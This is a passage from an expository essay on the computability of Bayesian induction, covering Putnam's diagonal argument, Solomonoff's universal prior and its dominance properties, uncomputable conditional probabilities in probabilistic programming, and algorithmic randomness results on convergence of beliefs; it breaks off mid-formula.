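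Putnam believed that scientists escape the argument because they propose theories. They can keep a queue of proposed hypotheses and always predict with the first one that fits the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg answers that this method is in the same position as Carnap's. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the method as a whole is a computable predictor, and it fails on its own diagonal sequence. If people supply them in a way no program can reproduce, a Bayesian agent can take suggestions from the same people.

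### Dominance

A prior ρ dominates a measure ν if there is a constant w > 0 such that ρ(x) ≥ w · ν(x) for every finite string x. The prior may then assign the data a lower probability than ν does, but lower by a factor of at most 1/w, however long the data get.

Putnam's argument shows that no computable measure dominates all computable measures. A computable prior ρ gives longer and longer beginnings of its diagonal sequence probabilities that approach 0. The measure concentrated on that sequence gives every beginning probability 1, so there is no constant w > 0 for which ρ is always at least w times that measure. Hutter shows that no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures either, or even all those whose values a program can print as exact fractions.

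The same limit applies to priors over the natural numbers, which an agent could use to weigh a numbered list of hypotheses. Hutter starts with a prior P that a program can calculate exactly. He divides the numbers into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and picks the number in each block that is least likely under P. A second prior, Q, gives the n-th pick probability 1/(n(n + 1)), and these probabilities add up to 1. The 21st block has 2²⁰ members, so P gives the least likely of them a probability of at most about one millionth, while Q gives it 1/462. The ratio of Q's probability to P's grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate Q.

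### A list that contains its own mixture

A prior that dominates every computable measure is easy to define. There are countably many computable measures, so we can number them μ₁, μ₂, … and take the sum of 2⁻ⁱ · μᵢ, which dominates each μᵢ with the constant 2⁻ⁱ. But if a program could list the measures, it could also compute this mixture, because the first twenty terms determine the sum to within a millionth. That would contradict Putnam's argument, so no program can list the computable measures. Such a program would have to determine which programs keep printing forever.

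Ray Solomonoff proposed a way round this in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. Instead of trying to leave out the programs that break down, we keep them all. Take every program that tosses coins and prints symbols without erasing any, whether or not it ever stops printing. The output of each such program has a lower semicomputable semimeasure as its distribution, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure arises in this way. Since we can list the programs, we can list the semimeasures ν₁, ν₂, … and define the universal prior as

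M(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · νᵢ(x), with wᵢ = 2^(−K(i)).

Here K(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number i, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. That condition ensures that the weights sum to at most 1.

M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, including every computable measure, and is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure. It is a semimeasure because it is a weighted sum of semimeasures. It is lower semicomputable because at stage t we can run the first t programs for t steps and add up the lower bounds they yield, and these totals rise toward M.

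Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, compares this to the step that makes universal computers possible. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that take a number and always return a number. We could then define g(i) as one more than the i-th function's answer on input i. This g would be computable and always return a number, so it should be on the list, but it would differ from every function there. The contradiction disappears if we also allow programs that sometimes run forever, because when g is the i-th function on the list, g(i) never returns an answer.

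Missing probability has the same effect for M. To construct a diagonal sequence, a program must find a continuation that M makes unlikely. The approximations to M only rise, so they give lower bounds on a continuation's probability but never upper bounds. If M were a measure, a lower bound on the probability of one symbol would give an upper bound on the probability of the other. But M is not a measure, because some programs in the mixture stop printing.

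The universal prior M can also be described using a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine when given a suitable prefix. If fair coin tosses supply the machine's program, M(x) is, up to a constant factor, the probability that the output begins with x. A program of length n has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so strings with short programs get more weight. Hutter takes this to combine Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts.

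Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why M predicts well. Biased coin flips generate exactly the same class of priors as fair ones, and the proof that M predicts well uses only dominance. Some dominating semimeasures cannot even be produced by feeding random input to a universal machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives one that assigns probability exactly 1/2 to each first symbol. A universal machine sometimes simulates a program that never prints anything, so its first-symbol probabilities sum to less than 1.

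### How many errors does the universal prior allow?

Suppose that a computable measure μ generates the data, and that M contains μ with weight w. Dominance gives ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ ln(1/w) for every string x of any length. The logarithm is a sum with one term per symbol, and each term compares the probabilities that μ and M gave that symbol. By Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes, the expected value of each term under μ, given the past, is at least twice the squared difference between the two forecasts. So the expected squared differences sum over all time to at most ½ ln(1/w).

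Writing x₍<t₎ for the symbols before step t, and K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, we get Solomonoff's bound for binary sequences:

Σₜ E[(M(0 | x₍<t₎) − μ(0 | x₍<t₎))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + constant.

The constant depends on which version of M we use, not on μ. If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the bound for the whole infinite future is ½ · 0.693 · 100, or about 35, plus the constant. A forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so leaving the constant aside, we should expect fewer than 3,500 such forecasts. Because the bound is finite, the difference between the forecasts converges to 0 with probability 1. As Hutter points out, we can't tell from the bound when the bad forecasts will occur, and one may come after a very long run of good ones.

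A second guarantee holds even if the data do not come from any measure. It concerns log loss, which is −log₂ p when a predictor gave probability p to the symbol that occurred. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 0 for certainty. By dominance, M's total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of any predictor on the list by at most log₂(1/w), or 100 bits in our example. If a 100-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, M gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times.

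Program length depends on the programming language. If translating from one language to another takes a prefix of a million bits, the bound of 35 can become about 347,000. The bound is always finite, but a bad enough choice of language can make it as large as we like. For any fixed amount of data, the universal prior therefore guarantees very little until we choose a language.

### Which priors dominate which classes?

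An agent could try to cover even more hypotheses than M does. Hutter asks, for seven classes of measures and semimeasures, whether some member of one class dominates every member of another. Four theorems settle all 49 cases:

- Some lower semicomputable semimeasure dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures. This is Levin's theorem about M.
- Some limit-computable measure dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Solomonoff proved this by normalising M.
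- No computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures.
- No limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

| Type of prior | Can it dominate all computable measures? | All lower semicomputable semimeasures? | All limit-computable measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| computable measure or semimeasure | no | no | no |
| lower semicomputable semimeasure | yes | yes | no |
| limit-computable measure or semimeasure | yes | yes | no |

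The theorem about limit-computable priors matters most here because it shows that none of them covers all the others. This rules out the natural next step after finding that a dominating prior must be uncomputable, which is to let agents hold any limit-computable belief and look for a dominating one among those.

To prove that none exists, suppose ρ is a limit-computable semimeasure. We may assume that ρ gives every finite string positive probability, since otherwise it would not dominate the fair-coin measure. By the limit lemma, a program with a halting oracle can calculate ρ to any precision and therefore print the diagonal sequence for ρ. By the limit lemma again, an ordinary program can compute each symbol of this sequence in the limit, so the measure that puts all its probability on the sequence is limit-computable. But ρ does not dominate this measure because, as before, the probabilities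 that ρ gives to the beginnings of the sequence approach 0.

We can repeat this proof with stronger oracles, so the same obstacle appears at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Levin's construction also works with these oracles. With a halting oracle, for example, we can define a universal prior that dominates all limit-computable measures, but this prior is not limit-computable itself.

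### Beyond the universal prior

The lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest of Hutter's classes that a limit-computable prior can dominate, but some limit-computable priors dominate a larger class. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber puts the strings of each length in alphabetical order and considers measures for which the total probability of all strings from x onward is lower semicomputable. He calls these measures cumulatively enumerable and proves that one of them dominates all the others and every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

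Schmidhuber's prior gives positive probability to some sequences to which M gives probability 0. One example is the binary digits of the number H, which encode the halting problem. Take the measure that puts all its probability on these digits. Its total from x onward is 1 if the digits of H come at or after x in alphabetical order, and 0 otherwise. A program can confirm that the total is 1 by waiting for the rising approximations H(t) to pass x, so this measure is cumulatively enumerable, and Schmidhuber's prior must give the digits of H positive probability. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure, including M, gives them probability 0.

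The difference arises because Schmidhuber's programs may revise what they have printed, provided that each revision moves the output forward in alphabetical order. The resulting prior is still limit-computable, and *The New AI* recommends it over Solomonoff's to anyone who is content with limit-computability. But no limit-computable prior is the best by this standard, because mixing it with the measure on its own diagonal sequence gives another limit-computable prior that dominates strictly more.

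Schmidhuber also goes in the opposite direction with the speed prior, which favours histories that a program can compute quickly. The histories that the fastest general method cannot compute within time t have a total probability of 1/t. A program can then find the most likely continuation of the history so far. The speed prior suits an agent that believes its world can be computed quickly, but the agent loses the guarantee of doing well in every computable world.

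### How hard is the universal prior to compute?

M's forecasts for the next symbol, M(0 | x) and M(1 | x), usually add up to less than 1. Solomonoff's normalisation rescales them to add up to 1 while keeping their ratio:

M_norm(x0) = M_norm(x) · M(x0)/(M(x0) + M(x1)),

and likewise for x1, starting from M_norm = 1 for the empty string. Applied to the semimeasure that loses half its probability before the first symbol and then behaves like a fair coin, the rule returns the fair-coin measure. M_norm is never smaller than M, so it dominates everything that M dominates and predicts at least as well by the bounds above.

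Normalising M loses the lower bounds, because M(x0) and M(x1) both have rising approximations but the approximation to their ratio may move either way. No other formula could avoid this, because any lower or upper semicomputable measure is computable, and no computable measure dominates all computable measures. A prior that dominates them all can therefore have one-sided bounds or be a measure, but not both.

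Forecasts, however, already lacked such lower bounds. To predict, an agent needs the ratio M(x0)/M(x). *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that such ratios are limit-computable but not lower semicomputable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) replaces the original proof with a shorter one by Sterkenburg, which runs as follows.

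Suppose a program could approximate M's forecasts from below. Starting from an empty sequence, we use the program to check in parallel what happens after adding each possible number of 1s, until we find a number after which M gives a further 1 a probability above 1/2. We must find one, because the current sequence followed by endless 1s is computable, so M's forecasts of 1 along it converge to 1. We add that many 1s, then a 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, so M's forecasts should converge to the correct symbols. But M gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, so no such program can exist.

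Leike and Hutter also study a prior they call the measure mixture, which removes from M the contribution of every program that prints only finitely many symbols. Its total probability is less than 1, but dividing by a constant makes it a measure. They place all four priors, and the conditional probabilities each gives to continuations, in the arithmetical hierarchy.

| Prior | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation, given a string |
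|---|---|---|
| universal prior M | lower semicomputable, not computable | limit-computable, neither lower nor upper semicomputable |
| normalised M | limit-computable, neither lower nor upper semicomputable | limit-computable, neither lower nor upper semicomputable |
| measure mixture | Π⁰₂, not limit-computable | Δ⁰₃, neither Σ⁰₂ nor Π⁰₂ |
| normalised measure mixture | Δ⁰₃, neither Σ⁰₂ nor Π⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, neither Σ⁰₂ nor Π⁰₂ |

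The measure mixture is harder to compute because "this program prints forever" takes two quantifiers: for every k, there is a step by which the program has printed k symbols. To prove that the mixture is not limit-computable, Leike and Hutter choose a Π⁰₂ set that is not limit-computable and build a universal machine with extra programs. The n-th extra program prints a marker string, then searches for answers to an endless series of questions about n, printing a 0 after each success. It prints forever exactly when n is in the set, and it adds to the marker's probability in the measure mixture only in that case. If the mixture were limit-computable, the set would be too. The proof works for specially built universal machines, so it leaves open whether another machine would give a measure mixture that is easier to compute.

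Repairing the defective programs is easier than removing them. Suppose each program on a list is meant to print the probability of any string as an exact fraction. With a halting oracle, we can check, one string length at a time, whether the program halts on every string of that length and whether its probabilities add up correctly. If a check fails, we ignore the program from then on and extend its last valid probabilities with fair coin tosses. Every program on the list now yields a computable measure, and every measure with exactly computable fractions appears. A program with a halting oracle can compute the weighted mixture of these measures, so the mixture is a limit-computable measure. It also dominates the computable measures without exact fractions, since each of these, once mixed with a fair coin, is within a constant factor of a measure on the list. An agent can therefore have a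 prior that is a proper measure and covers every computable measure, at the same level of computability as M_norm and without using semimeasures.

### Is this a universal method of prediction?

Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses of "universal". A predictor is universally reliable if it converges to the correct probabilities whenever a computable measure generates the data. M does this, but it counts as success in every possible case only if nature is computable, which is difficult to assess. A predictor is universally optimal if it does about as well as any method anyone could use, whatever nature is like. The claim that M is universally optimal looks easier to defend, because the methods people can use are plausibly all programs, and M's total log loss is within a constant of any program's.

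But an optimal method should be usable. If only programs count as usable methods, M does not qualify. We could relax the requirement to accept every predictor whose underlying semimeasure is lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg objects that a predictor has to issue forecasts, and M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable. Accepting all predictors with limit-computable forecasts does not help either, because by the diagonal argument no predictor in that class is optimal among them.

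Sterkenburg also asks how anyone would use M in practice. The forecaster has to stop and announce a number before the next symbol arrives, even though the approximations may still change. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, so there is a computable sequence that it never learns. If no program can decide when to stop, people cannot follow the procedure just by running programs. I find no gap in this argument, and it applies equally to M_norm, Schmidhuber's prior and the repaired mixture.

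Defenders can still treat M as an ideal to approximate. Solomonoff called it a kind of "gold standard" for induction. Sterkenburg thinks this ideal gives very little guidance, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of M for some choice of universal machine and time limit, and every computable approximation loses M's universal reliability. Sven Neth argues that defenders face a dilemma. They can answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by pointing out that all versions of M agree in the limit when a computable measure generates the data. But if they answer the objection that M is uncomputable by turning to computable approximations, they undermine that first reply, because two approximations need not agree even in the limit.

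Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the strongest recent defence in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They accept that every computable predictor has a rival, computable in about the same time, that beats it by an unlimited amount on some sequence, and that simplicity depends on the language. They respond by giving the universal machine access to everything the predictor already knows, coded as an endless string q, so that programs using this knowledge become short. They then prove that another predictor can beat this version of M only to the extent that its program contains information about the data that q lacks. For example, the program of a rival whose total log loss is 50 bits lower must contain about 50 bits of such information, up to a constant that depends on the machine.

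This theorem largely resolves the complaint about arbitrary languages, because the predictor's own knowledge determines most of the choice. It does not resolve the objection about stopping, since the version of M that uses q is still uncomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues call it a formal optimum, not a practical algorithm, and see some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg thinks it more useful to study the particular assumptions built into each learning system. The universal prior fails as a method of prediction for the reason Putnam gave in 1963, but it can serve as a benchmark, because a bound on how far any predictor can beat it holds whether or not the prior can be computed.

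Hutter's ideal agent AIXI extends this prior from prediction to action. It replaces M with a mixture of all lower semicomputable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. AIXI then follows a policy that maximizes expected discounted reward under this mixture, and no program can compute that policy.

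## Can a computable agent compute its updated beliefs?

An agent with a computable prior μ can compute its updated beliefs after any finite history x for which μ(x) is positive. Its updated probability that the history continues with y is μ(xy)/μ(x). To compute this ratio, a program first approximates μ(x) more and more closely until it finds a positive lower bound, say 0.01. An error of δ in each of μ(xy) and μ(x) then changes the ratio by at most about 200δ, so computing both to within 0.000005 gives the ratio to within about 0.001. If μ(x) is 0, the search for a lower bound never ends, but if μ generates the history, the agent will almost surely never observe such an x.

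The agent can also update by sampling histories from μ until one begins with x, then looking at what comes next. This takes 1/μ(x) samples on average, which is more than a million for 20 tosses of a fair coin. Many models allow faster methods, but some probably do not. For example, if the observation is the output of a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to invert) on a random string, sampling the string given the output means inverting the function.

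An agent that learns something other than a finite history may be unable to compute its updated beliefs, even if what it learned had positive prior probability. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, also require that finitely many observations almost surely settle whether the event happened. For example, under the computable prior described earlier, the probability H that a 1 ever appears is uncomputable. If the agent learns that a 1 will appear at some time, its probability that the first 1 comes at time t becomes pₜ/H, where pₜ is the computable prior probability. For some t, pₜ is positive, so a program that computed pₜ/H would let us compute H by dividing pₜ by the result, which is impossible.

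### Measurements with probability zero

Many models treat a measurement, such as a length, as an exact real number. If the measured quantity X has a continuous distribution, every exact value x has probability 0, so the usual formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. Kolmogorov instead defined the conditional probability of an event as a function of x. Integrating this function over any range of values, weighted by the distribution of X, must give the probability that the event occurs and X falls in that range. This does not determine the function's value at any single x, because changing one value does not affect the integrals.

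The event alone does not determine which value to choose. Suppose we pick A and B independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then learn that they are equal. If we learned this by measuring A − B as 0, then A exceeds 1/2 with probability 1/2. If we learned it by measuring A/B as 1, the probability is 3/4, because large numbers can differ by more than small ones while their ratio stays within ε of 1. This is a case of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. But once we fix the quantity being measured, there is often a conditional probability that varies continuously with x. Any two continuous versions agree at every x whose neighbourhoods all have positive probability, so we can ask whether a program computes the conditional probability at those points.

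Sometimes the conditional probability has no continuous version. Ackerman and colleagues give an example that starts with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X is drawn from a list of all the rational numbers between 0 and 1, each with positive probability, and if it lands tails, X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Given X, the probability of heads is 1 if X is rational and 0 if it is irrational. No program can compute this from the digits of X, because any finite number of digits fits both a rational and an irrational number. But a program can make its average error as small as we like by answering "heads" only when X is very close to one of the first few rationals on the list.

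### Halting times hidden in the digits

The main construction uses two numbers, X and Y, between 0 and 1. The conditional probability is continuous except on a set of probability 0, but no program can make even the average error in approximating it as small as we like.

We draw Y uniformly and select the first program if Y is between 1/2 and 1, the second if Y is between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on, so the n-th program has probability 2⁻ⁿ. We then generate the binary digits of X by coin tosses while simulating the selected program, one step per digit. Each digit is 1 with probability 1/2, except that if the program halts at step t, the t-th digit is 1 with probability 1/3. We can generate the t-th digit after simulating only t steps, without knowing whether the program ever halts, so the joint distribution of X and Y is computable.

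Now suppose we observe that X is exactly x and want to know which program Y selected. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the prior probability of each program by the density that it gives to x:

- 4/3 if the program halts at some step t and the t-th digit of x is 0
- 2/3 if it halts at some step t and the t-th digit of x is 1
- 1 if it never halts

We then divide by a total that is the same for every program, so it cancels when we compare two programs. Suppose program 1 is an obvious endless loop. Before the observation, the odds of program 2 against program 1 were 1/2. Afterwards they are 2/3 or 1/3 if program 2 halts, and still 1/2 if it does not. We could tell these cases apart if we could compute the two conditional probabilities to any requested precision. The same comparison works for every other program, so computing the conditional distribution of Y given X would solve the halting problem.

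The argument so far doesn't rule out a program that computes the conditional distribution only for values of x that no program can generate. To rule this out, we can choose the digits of x with coin tosses. If the conditional distribution were computable for a set of values with positive probability, this procedure would print the full list of answers to the halting problem with positive probability. By the theorem of de Leeuw and colleagues, some program would then print the list without tossing coins, which is impossible. Ackerman and colleagues give a different proof, which covers sets with probability above 5/6.

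The joint distribution does not reveal the halting times, because the first k digits of X are the same for a program that halts after step k as for one that never halts. The agent can compute its beliefs about Y given these k digits. If program 2 halts at step 10¹⁰⁰, the odds of program 2 against program 1 stay at 1/2 until the agent reads digit 10¹⁰⁰, then move to 2/3 or 1/3. The beliefs converge as the agent reads more digits, but no program can compute how many digits are enough for a given precision. With a halting oracle, a program could compute the conditional distribution.

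### How hard is conditioning in general?

Ackerman and colleagues also construct a pair of variables whose conditional probabilities are infinitely differentiable but still uncomputable, so smoothness does not remove the problem. *On Computability and Disintegration* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2015) uses a simpler version. If the selected program halts at step t, X has density 1 + cos(2ᵗ⁺¹πx), and if it never halts, X has density 1. Each program also has an equally likely copy whose density has a minus sign in front of the cosine. The cosines cancel, so X is uniform overall. Observing that X is exactly 0 doubles the probability of each original program that halts but does not change the probability of those that never halt. Computing the conditional distribution for this single observation would therefore solve the halting problem.

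The 2015 paper also shows that the general problem of conditioning joint distributions that have a unique continuous conditional is exactly as hard as finding the limit of an arbitrary convergent sequence. A program can solve either problem with one call to a solver for the other. The wave construction shows that conditioning is at least this hard. It is no harder, because the conditional given X = x is the limit of the conditionals given that X lies in smaller and smaller intervals around x. Each of those events has positive probability, so we can condition on it by division. For a computable x, the exact conditional is therefore limit-computable, like the forecasts of the universal prior, even though the prior here is computable.

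### Why noise helps

An agent can compute its updated beliefs with Bayes' rule if a program can compute the density of X given each value of Y, and this density is positive and bounded. In the digit construction, the density is positive and never exceeds 4/3, but computing it requires determining whether the selected program halts.

Noise supplies a density that a program can compute. Suppose an instrument reports X = U + E, where U is the true quantity and E is an error that is independent of U and of everything else the agent wants to infer. If the error has density p, the density of a reading x given U = u is p(x − u), however complicated the distribution of U. The probability of an event A given the reading is then

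P(A | X = x) = E[1_A · p(x − U)] / E[p(x − U)],

where 1_A is 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise, and both expectations are over the agent's prior. If p is computable and bounded, a program can compute both expectations, and if p is also positive everywhere, as for Gaussian noise, the division always works. This is the most useful positive result of Ackerman and colleagues, because it places almost no restriction on the rest of the model.

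The noise must be smooth enough for its density to be computable. A density is the derivative of a cumulative distribution function, and a computable function can have a continuous derivative that no program computes. The derivative is always computable if the function is twice continuously differentiable.

Noise blurs fine detail. In the wave construction, a program that halts late produces a wave with very narrow peaks and troughs, which noise averages out. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 and a reading well inside the interval, the wave shrinks to about 13% of its original height if the program halts at step 5, and to about 10⁻¹⁴ of that height if it halts at step 7. We can therefore simulate each program for a few steps and ignore what it does later, with a known bound on the error.

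The noisy conditionals converge to the exact conditional as the noise decreases. But no program can compute how little noise is needed for a given precision, because we could use such a program to compute the exact conditional, which is uncomputable.

Some models have computable posteriors even without noise or densities. Freer and Roy proved this for exchangeable sequences, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, in which the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. They show how to turn any program that samples such a sequence into one that computes the posterior for the hidden distribution, given the observations so far.

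### Can software automate inference?

In a probabilistic programming language, users write a program that simulates their model, and the system works out what the observed data imply about the hidden variables. The results above rule out a system that does this for every computable model, however slowly it runs. No system can guarantee even partial answers for every such model. Ackerman and colleagues show how to take any program that outputs only true facts about conditional distributions and rewrite the description of any computable joint distribution so that the program outputs nothing informative about it.

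Most models that statisticians use avoid the problem, because they combine standard distributions that have computable densities or include measurement noise. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* likewise concludes that the pathological cases do not come up in practice, although no language that can express every computable model can support conditioning in all of them.

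One way to make conditioning computable is to restrict what counts as an observation. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Conditional Probability and Bayesian Updating in Programming* (Di Gianantonio and Edalat, 2025) represents an observation by two disjoint events, O and O′, each of which a program can confirm when it happens. For example, O could be "the length is between 2.99 and 3.01" and O′ "the length is below 2.99 or above 3.01". The paper defines the conditional probability of U as P(U and O)/(1 − P(O′)) and proves that it is computable. When O and O′ together have probability 1, this is the usual ratio. For "a 1 ever appears", no finite observation confirms the opposite, so O′ is empty and the formula divides by 1 instead of H, which gives only a lower bound on the usual conditional probability. For an exact measurement, there is no event O that a program could confirm, so the framework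 gives no useful answer.

*Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) shows that current probabilistic programming languages also give wrong answers in cases unrelated to the halting problem. Languages such as Stan and Pyro weight each simulated run by the density or probability it gives to the observed value. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 or set to 0 or 1 by a second fair toss. If we observe that Z is exactly 1, it almost certainly came from the second toss, because a uniform number has probability 0 of being exactly 1. The weighting rule gives the second toss a probability of only 1/3, because it compares a probability of 1/2 with a density of 1. If X is Gaussian and we observe that X² is exactly 4, some systems give every run weight 0, while others make users add artificial noise, which changes the model.

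Saad derives a version of Bayes' rule that handles both cases for a large class of programs. It keeps only the execution paths on which the observation has the fewest continuous dimensions. For Z = 1, this leaves only the toss. It then divides the prior density of each possibility by a factor for how fast the observed quantity changes there. For X² = 4, this gives X = 2 and X = −2 equal probability. The rule defines the correct answer, but applying it requires knowing the smallest number of dimensions on any path that could produce the observation. If the observed variables were sampled directly, a system can use the smallest number found in its simulations so far. This estimate almost surely becomes correct eventually, but after any finite number of runs, a rarer path may still lower it.

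An agent that receives symbols from a finite list never has to condition on an exact real number. If a sensor reports a measurement digit by digit, the agent has read only finitely many digits at any time, and it can update on them by dividing one probability by another. In the digit construction, it can therefore always compute its current beliefs about Y, but it cannot in general compute how far the remaining digits of the same measurement would change them.

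## What can such an agent learn in the limit, and can it tell when it has?

An agent that keeps updating may want to forecast the next observation, estimate a fixed quantity that depends on the whole history, or name the measure that produces the data. Suppose the data come from a coin with a computable bias, and the agent starts with the uniform prior over biases. Its forecast of the next toss and its estimate of the long-run frequency of 1s both converge to the bias with probability 1. Naming the measure is harder because the agent must settle on a program that computes the bias exactly, and no learning program can do this for every coin with a computable bias.

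### Which histories are random?

A theorem that holds with probability 1 may fail on some histories, and algorithmic randomness can identify them. Given a computable measure, such as that of a fair coin, a test is a lower semicomputable function that gives each infinite history a score from 0 to infinity and has a finite expected score. A history fails the test if its score is infinite, which happens with probability 0. For example, with a fair coin, the score could be the number of 0s before the first 1. A program can approximate this score from below by counting 0s, its expected value is 1, and only the history of all 0s fails.

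A history is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test, and Schnorr random if it passes every test whose expected score is computable. Some tests have an uncomputable expected score. One such test adds 1 to the score for each n where the n-th program halts at some step t and the n digits of the history after the t-th are all 0. Its expected score is H, the number that encodes the halting problem. Kurtz randomness is weaker still and requires only that the history belong to every event of probability 1 that finitely many observations can confirm.

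These notions identify the histories on which forecasts succeed. The universal prior's forecasts converge to the true ones because dominance limits their total expected error. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, study computable priors on single histories. Let ν be the measure that generates the data and μ the agent's prior. At each step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their forecasts is the expected value, under ν, of the logarithm of the ratio of ν's forecast to μ's. If the expected total of these divergences is finite, as it is when μ dominates ν, then the total, as a function of the history, is a test. The total is therefore finite on every Martin-Löf random history, so the forecasts converge there. If the expected total is also computable, the same holds on every Schnorr random history.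 Huttegger and colleagues show that these results characterise both kinds of randomness.

### Lévy's upward theorem

Let f be a quantity that the whole history determines, such as the long-run frequency of 1s or the answer to a yes-or-no question, coded as 1 or 0. After n observations, the agent's estimate of f is the expected value of f given those observations. For a yes-or-no question, this is the agent's probability of "yes". Paul Lévy proved in 1937 that if f has a finite expected absolute value, the agent's prior assigns probability 1 to the estimates converging to the true value of f.

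To see why, choose a small ε and write f = g + r, where g depends only on the first k observations, for some k, and the expected value of |r| is at most ε². After k observations the agent knows g, so any remaining error comes from estimating r. The agent's successive estimates of |r| behave like a fair game, since the expected next estimate always equals the current one. A fair game that starts at or below ε² and never falls below 0 reaches ε with probability at most ε. The true value of |r| also reaches ε with probability at most ε. So with probability at least 1 − 2ε, every estimate of f from step k on is within 2ε of its true value.

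If a program can find k for any given ε, the agent can work out in advance how many observations it needs and how confident it can be in the result. For a nonnegative, lower semicomputable f with a computable expected value, a program can find k by improving its lower bound on f until the expected gap between the bound and f is at most ε². For other quantities, k may not be computable.

### Where do the estimates converge, and how fast?

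*Algorithmic randomness, effective disintegrations, and rates of convergence to the truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) identifies the histories on which Lévy's theorem holds for several classes of nonnegative, lower semicomputable quantities. Its results apply to any computable prior, and to exact real-valued measurements as well as symbols, provided the agent can condition on them in a suitably computable way. All the results concern Kurtz random histories.

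If the class contains the quantities with a computable expected value, the estimates all converge to the truth on exactly the Schnorr random histories. The same is true if we require the expected value of fᵖ to be computable, for any fixed computable p ≥ 1.

If we require only that fᵖ have a finite expected value, for a fixed computable p > 1, then the histories on which all the estimates converge are exactly the density random ones. These are the Martin-Löf random histories on which the agent learns the truth about every event that finitely many observations would confirm if it happened.

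Martin-Löf randomness alone is not enough for this. Chaitin's number is the probability that a universal machine halts when fair coin tosses supply its program. Its sequence of binary digits, ω, is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin, and a program can approximate the number from below. Suppose an agent with the fair-coin prior asks whether its history comes before ω in alphabetical order. A program can confirm a "yes" by waiting for the approximation to pass the history. If the history is ω itself, the answer is "no", but after n digits the agent's probability of "yes" is the number whose binary digits are the remaining digits of ω. Because ω is random, this probability never converges.

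An intermediate class consists of quantities f that have lower approximations with computable p-th moments. These approximations approach f faster than any power of 1/s at stage s, but the agent need not be able to compute how close they are. For p > 1, the estimates of all these quantities converge on exactly the histories that Huttegger and colleagues call maximal Doob random. Every Martin-Löf random history is maximal Doob random, and every maximal Doob random history is Schnorr random, but Huttegger and colleagues do not know whether either converse fails.

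For each ε, a rate of convergence gives a stage after which the estimates stay within ε of the truth. For quantities with a computable expected value, Huttegger and colleagues prove that a program with access to the whole history can compute a rate on every Schnorr random history. A program without that access can compute one if the history is computably dominated, meaning that every function computable from it is eventually below some computable function. But under the fair-coin measure, almost no histories are computably dominated, and they leave open whether the other Schnorr random histories have computable rates.

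For yes-or-no questions, the agent's probabilities converge at a computable rate with probability 1. Let U be an event with a computable probability that finitely many observations would confirm if it happened. For each s, a program can find a stage kₛ by which observations will have confirmed U, except on a part of U with probability at most 4⁻ˢ. The agent's probability for that remaining part is a fair game, so the chance that it ever reaches 2⁻ˢ is at most 2⁻ˢ. These bounds have a finite sum, so with probability 1 it reaches 2⁻ˢ for only finitely many values of s. For every other s, if U does not happen, the agent's probability for U stays below 2⁻ˢ from stage kₛ on. If U does happen, the agent's probability for it eventually reaches 1. A program that stores suitable stages for the exceptional values of s therefore computes a rate of convergence. This argument covers every Martin-Löf random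 history, and a version with a stronger bound on fair games covers every Schnorr random history. The agent doesn't know which values are exceptional, but it can bound the probability that any lie beyond a given s.

If the expected value is not computable, there may be no computable rate of convergence. Huttegger and colleagues show this using the halting problem. In a simpler version of their construction, a fair coin generates the history. Let U be the event that, for some i, the i-th program halts at some step t and the next i + 10 digits after the t-th are all 0. The probability of U is less than one in a thousand. On a density random history outside U, the agent's probability for U converges to 0. But if program i halts at step n or later, that probability is still at least 2^(−(i+10)) after n digits, because the i + 10 digits that matter have not yet begun. If we could compute a stage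 n from which the probability stays below 2^(−(i+10)), we could decide whether program i ever halts by running it for n steps, because a program still running then would never halt. A computable rate would therefore solve the halting problem. For a density random history in U, the same argument works if we replace 10 with a large enough number.

In that example the agent can only approach its own probabilities from below. A computable rate may be missing even if a program can compute every estimate exactly. Recall that H(t) is the lower bound on H at stage t. Toss a fair coin and let

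f = Σₜ ±(H(t) − H(t − 1)),

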